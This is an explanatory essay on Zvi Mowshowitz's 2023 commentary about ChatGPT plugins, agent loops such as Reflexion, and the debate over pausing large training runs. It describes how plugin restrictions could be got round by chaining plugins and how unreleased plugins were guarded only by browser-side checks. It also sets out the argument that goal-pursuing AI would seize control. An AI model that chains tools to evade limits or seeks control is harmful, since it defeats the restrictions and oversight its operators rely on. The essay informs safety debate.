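Mowshowitz addressed this question in a companion post, *GPT-4 Plugs In*. He thought OpenAI's testers had found many problems but had looked for the wrong kind. He accepted that the two restrictions were real, but a user could get round them by switching on another plugin. For example, it matters less that the browser cannot submit a form if Zapier can send an email. He also reported that people had already found more than 80 unreleased plugins, and that only checks in the user's own browser blocked access to them.

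He then raised an objection to his own alarm. Developers could already use the API to connect GPT-4 to any program they liked and run it in a loop. If that was dangerous, the danger existed before plugins.

He replied that plugins would lead more people to do it, because users no longer had to know how to program and would be more inclined to trust something from OpenAI. Builders had less work to do and a much larger audience. Everyone might also get into bad habits, such as handing over data and permissions without thinking. One reader argued that someone who has to connect a model to their email by hand has time to wonder why nobody offers this as a product, whereas an official button suggests that experts have already checked it.

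Mowshowitz missed a fourth reason until a commenter pointed it out. He had assumed that OpenAI only described the plugins to the model in the prompt, which any developer could do. The commenter called this "straight misinformation" and cited a blog post by Stephen Wolfram, founder of the company behind the Wolfram plugin, in which he explained that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to recognise when to ask a plugin for help. Mowshowitz asked the commenter to say "this is wrong" next time, then read Wolfram's post, admitted the error and revised his own post. However, he left in the claim that users could do everything OpenAI was doing.

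The commenter was also only partly right. He argued that the model could not be reading the plugin descriptions each time, because they would take up too much of its context window. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it did read them. The model evidently relied on both the training and the descriptions. Even so, the correction strengthened Mowshowitz's case, because training in tool use produces a changed model, which ARC had not tested either. Another reader suspected that the model was a version of GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4, since the announcement did not name it.

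Some readers thought an early release might help. One argued that if companies were going to build these systems anyway, it was better for the systems to break "while stakes are low" and teach the public something. Another replied that people might get used to small harms, such as leaks of private data, and underestimate the larger ones.

### Agents and access to accounts

Mowshowitz opens the list of topics in AI #5 with a sentence he had missed when he reviewed the "Sparks" paper. The sentence describes equipping language models with "agency and intrinsic motivation" as a "fascinating and important direction for future research". Mowshowitz thought this was about the worst thing a company could work on. He leaves out the published paper's caveat that such work would need great care over safety.

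Mowshowitz worried that an AI built to pursue a goal might end up pursuing something its makers did not want. He also worried that, before that became a problem, some people would tell the AI to do harm and it might obey. "There will be an agent. There will be a goal," he wrote. The LessWrong copy of the post shows what he had in mind, in a line missing from the Substack version. The line announces a "task-driven autonomous agent" that used GPT-4 to set itself tasks and carry them out. The agent's maker soon released the code under the name BabyAGI.

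Reflexion, which the post treats as an easy way to get better answers, is also a method for building agents. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the model attempts a task and an evaluator, which may be another copy of the model, scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and the program adds this note to the text the model reads on its next attempt. The method doesn't require retraining the model, so anyone with access to the API could use it.

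In one test the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a text-based house. It picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp elsewhere and failed. It then noted that it should have gone to the lamp first, and it succeeded on the second attempt. Over repeated attempts it completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model wrote its own tests, ran them and revised its program when they failed. Shinn and colleagues report that it solved 91% of the problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. These figures come from a later version of the paper than the one Mowshowitz could have read. OpenAI had reported 67% for a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, so the size of the gain depends on which GPT-4 score is used for comparison.

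The method works only if the model can recognise its failures. On another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. About 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests there were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval, so the model often stopped too early. On 50 difficult problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, tests without reflection left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Reflexion also brought no clear improvement on a simulated shopping site, where the researchers gave up after four rounds.

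Mowshowitz concluded that anyone willing to query a model several times could get substantially better answers, and that the question was what this cost. The result also matters for safety testing, because a developer tests a model before release with the methods available then, and someone may publish a better one the following week. ARC's loop was a reasonable guess at what users would build, but it could not include methods that nobody had tried yet.

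Other products in the post required users' trust in a more ordinary sense. One start-up offered an assistant that would write a new application for every request and run it with all of the user's permissions. Mowshowitz preferred the assistants that Microsoft and Google had announced, which would do specific things that a user could check first. Another product, Rewind, recorded everything on a user's computer and let ChatGPT search it. He thought this was safer but less useful, because it could retrieve information but not act on it.

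He stayed off the start-up's waiting list because even a small yearly risk of identity theft could outweigh the benefit. If a theft would cost someone $10,000 and the service is worth $200 a year to them, a 2% yearly risk cancels the benefit. He had no estimate of the actual risk and had seen no discussion of how to make one. His rule of thumb was to trust as few companies as possible with his accounts, and he settled on one because zero was unrealistic.

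### What became of plugins and agents

Mowshowitz had expected plugins to have a huge practical effect, but in this form they did not catch on. By June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told developers that demand was weak except for browsing, and that many companies would rather build ChatGPT into their own products than offer those products through ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew plugins in the spring of 2024.

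The idea behind them spread anyway. OpenAI let users build custom versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services, and in January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that could click, type and fill in forms on websites. Mowshowitz had wondered how long OpenAI would limit its browser to reading, and it did so for less than two years. By late 2026 agents were doing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers also still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps up to three notes on its past failures, much as the original did.

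## Should the training of larger models have been paused?

In the last week of March 2023, people began to argue about whether companies should train larger models. Tyler Cowen wanted them to go ahead, the pause letter called for a pause of at least six months, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide ban with no end date. Mowshowitz supported the letter, with reservations.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

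Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on 27 March. He argued that Americans had spent decades in an unusually quiet period, with their country dominant and no radical change in technology, and that AI was about to end it. He thought nobody could know what AI would lead to, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses knew what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism", meaning that every specific future, including extinction, should be treated as a distant possibility.

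Agnosticism alone is no reason to build something, just as someone who has no idea whether a plane can land safely does not board it. Cowen raised this objection himself. He answered it in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press's title for its reprint, by arguing that abstaining was not an option. The quiet period would end anyway, so Americans might as well get the benefits of AI. If they waited, China might take the lead, and he saw no hope of an international agreement when countries could not even make the United Nations work.

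Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, named the fallacy he saw in this, which is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Killing everyone might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could want, along with uranium or converts to their religion. He argued that this doesn't make the risk 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more harmless ones. He also thought history didn't settle the matter, since no major invention has wiped out humanity but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number.

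Alexander added that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same fault as the list of alien motives. It would give 50% each to extinction, a golden age and a world much like today's, which adds up to more than 100%. Cowen's point about China does not depend on uncertainty, and Alexander did not answer it.

In a line-by-line reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz supposed that humanity had a 50% chance of dying if America built AGI first and a 75% chance if China did. America might then have a reason to race, he wrote, but it should still admit that the risk was 50%. He did not endorse these numbers.

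Mowshowitz's main point was that many different paths lead to AI taking control, so uncertainty about the details does not make that outcome unlikely. He reasoned that if people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, somebody will give it a goal, and taking control helps with almost any ambitious goal. Cowen's examples do little to rebut this argument, because a printing press cannot pursue a goal. But the argument assumes that developers will fail to build powerful systems that accept limits, and nobody could test that in 2023. Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about GPT-4 itself and expected it to bring great benefits.

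### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had come.

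The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio signed. Other signatories included Gary Marcus and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter had over 1,100 signatories on the first morning, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), and eventually more than 31,000. It had leaked before the institute was ready, and pranksters added fake signatures for Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

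Mowshowitz expected the pause itself to do very little. He thought at most four organisations could train anything above GPT-4 in the next six months. During a pause, they could still collect data, improve their methods, build plugins and use their chips on existing models. OpenAI would start training GPT-5 six months later, but with nearly six months of improvements to its methods.

Mowshowitz valued the pause as practice at cooperating. Companies often fail to cooperate because none of them believes the others will, and a small, undemanding agreement could change that. He also thought training was the best stage to limit, since it takes a great deal of money, expertise and specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on a finished model.

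Mowshowitz had two main complaints about the letter. It mixed everyday harms, such as lost jobs, with existential risk, and it demanded confidence that a powerful system's effects would be positive before anyone developed it. He thought no new technology with wide effects could meet that standard, so the demand was close to an unstated ban. He would have asked developers to be certain that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish a risk assessment before releasing it. His version leaves out jobs, but "certain" is stricter than "confident", so it could also amount to a ban.

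### The objections he took seriously

Mowshowitz thought some of the letter's critics had reasonable objections and others did not. He considered critics reasonable if they thought AGI was far away or that language models were not leading to it, since they then had no reason to support a pause.

Others feared a "hardware overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause and companies keep buying them, so the first training run afterwards could be a sudden and dangerous jump. Mowshowitz took this seriously for a long pause but not for one of six months. He also answered the worry that OpenAI would lose its lead to less careful rivals, arguing that a lead six months could wipe out was not worth much.

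Mowshowitz agreed that regulation usually turns out badly and that enforcing a lasting ban could require nightmarish surveillance. He answered that the first six months would be voluntary. But the letter, which he had reproduced in full, also said that if the labs did not agree quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." So the critics who discussed government enforcement had read the letter correctly, and his answer works only if the companies agree.

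Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz replied that six weeks would achieve nothing and nobody would agree to six years. Aaronson also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz thought this was a very good question. His only answer was robust checks that a new model was nowhere near dangerous, and nobody had designed those checks yet.

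### Too little, or the wrong danger?

Yudkowsky chose not to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that making such a system safe could take thirty years or more, and that nobody would survive a fatal mistake to learn from it. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted countries to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

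Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He explained two days later that he meant conventional attacks, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. The plan follows fairly directly from his premise, because a government sure that a data centre would kill everyone would almost certainly destroy it. Most people who disagreed with him thought the risk was much lower or much less certain.

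Some of the researchers the letter cited also criticized it. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote about the harms of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together by probability. They responded to the letter on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Their response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute DAIR, said that the harms of AI already exist and come from the people and companies that deploy it. The four wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype",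 as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported.

The Future of Life Institute replied that people could work on present and future harms at the same time. That is true, but a pause in training does not help someone whom an existing system treats unfairly, and better working conditions would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Mowshowitz noticed that the letter's passages on everyday harms had persuaded few of the people who cared most about those harms.

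### Defining "more powerful than GPT-4"

Stokes (2023) objected in *AI Safety* that nobody could say what made one model more powerful than another, so the letter's central demand was unclear. Mitchell made the same complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Mowshowitz thought the problem was easy to solve. A rule could stop any model that predicted the next word better than a set score. It could also cap computing power, data and parameters separately, or some combination of them. The institute likewise suggested limiting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

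A standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

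OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a law had set the limit at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimate of the actual pace. After three years, a developer could get the same result with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who used the full limit could train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute, or 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the old methods. Models could therefore become far more capable without exceeding the limit. Yudkowsky foresaw this problem and proposed lowering the limit over time. In this example, it would have to halve every year to keep capabilities from rising.

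A cap on prediction scores would not have this weakness, because the score measures the result of training. A regulator would not have to wait for the finished model, since a developer can forecast its score from much smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But the cap would miss later improvements such as reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which do not necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

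Stokes was right that the letter left its key phrase undefined, but lawmakers soon found a definition they could use.

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers had to report training plans and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
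| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, the European threshold would have covered GPT-4, while the American one would have covered only training runs more than about five times as large. These laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and they don't stop anyone from training a model. A rough measure is good enough for that purpose, but compute would work much less well as a permanent limit on what AI can do.

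### What a training pause could not reach

Even a perfect limit on new training would have left existing models in circulation. Meta had released its Llama models to researchers in February 2023, and copies quickly leaked online. Stanford researchers turned one of the Llama models into Alpaca, which followed instructions. Meta responded with takedown notices to sites that hosted the files. GPT4All, another model based on Llama, could run on an ordinary computer without a graphics chip.

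Mowshowitz found Dolly, released by Databricks, the most striking case. It had only 6 billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3, and training it to follow instructions took only three hours. If that training used ten million tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of GPT-4's estimated total. Any compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing. Mowshowitz suspected that other changes to a model might be just as easy, and was surprised that hardly anyone was discussing them.

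Dolly was still much weaker than GPT-4. A few hours of extra training can change how a model behaves but add little to what it knows, so somebody still has to pay for the large training run first. A pause could therefore limit how capable the next leaked or freely released model would be, although it could do nothing about Llama. Mowshowitz thought there was almost no hope of controlling what people built on Llama, and that this strengthened the case for limiting training.

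### Mixed loyalties

Supporting a pause went against Mowshowitz's instincts. He agreed with accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, on almost everything except AI and a few kinds of dangerous research. He wanted more building and fewer permits. He wrote that hearing the usual opponents of progress turn on AI gave him "the instinctive urge to damn the torpedoes and go full speed ahead." Many of their arguments would have applied equally well to a printing press. He could only imagine how strong that urge must be in people who did not share his fear of extinction.

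Some people who did share it were starting to doubt their own work. The Lightcone offices in Berkeley, a shared workplace for people trying to make advanced AI safe, closed at the end of March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* estimates that 500 to 600 people had used them since August 2021, and puts rent, food and contractors at about $110,000 a month. The organisers could have kept paying, but they closed the offices because they feared that the culture there was not making things better and that the wider movement might be speeding up AI.

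They had made the decision about two weeks before the letter appeared, so the letter did not prompt it. In the discussion of the closure, one person complained that many researchers mainly wanted to make the field look respectable. Another replied that most were trying to make progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on careers and charity, thought the safety movement might have brought advanced AI forward by several years, but that without it nobody would have worried about safety when the technology arrived. Mowshowitz found this plausible. He was glad that the letter's supporters had at last said openly what they wanted.

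### No pause followed

No lab announced a pause. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, which supports Mowshowitz's view that a six-month pause would have done OpenAI little harm. A pause might have hurt Google more, because it was already training Gemini in May. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

The letter probably did more for public debate. Goudarzi (2023) reported that on 30 May, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not call for a pause. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed events since the letter, including a stronger draft of the EU's law, hearings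 in Congress and meetings at the White House. It is hard to say how many of these the letter caused, since GPT-4 was also alarming politicians.

In autumn 2025 the institute tried again, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures at first, and the total later passed 134,000. This proposal set conditions for ending the ban instead of an end date. But superintelligence is even harder to define than "more powerful than GPT-4", so Stokes's objection applies to it more strongly.

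As of December 2026, companies are still training larger models, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate them. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closest to the pause letter because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Cowen's objection about China still matters, since the best freely available models are now Chinese and only months behind the leaders. But in November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning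 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, so an agreement may be less hopeless than he thought.
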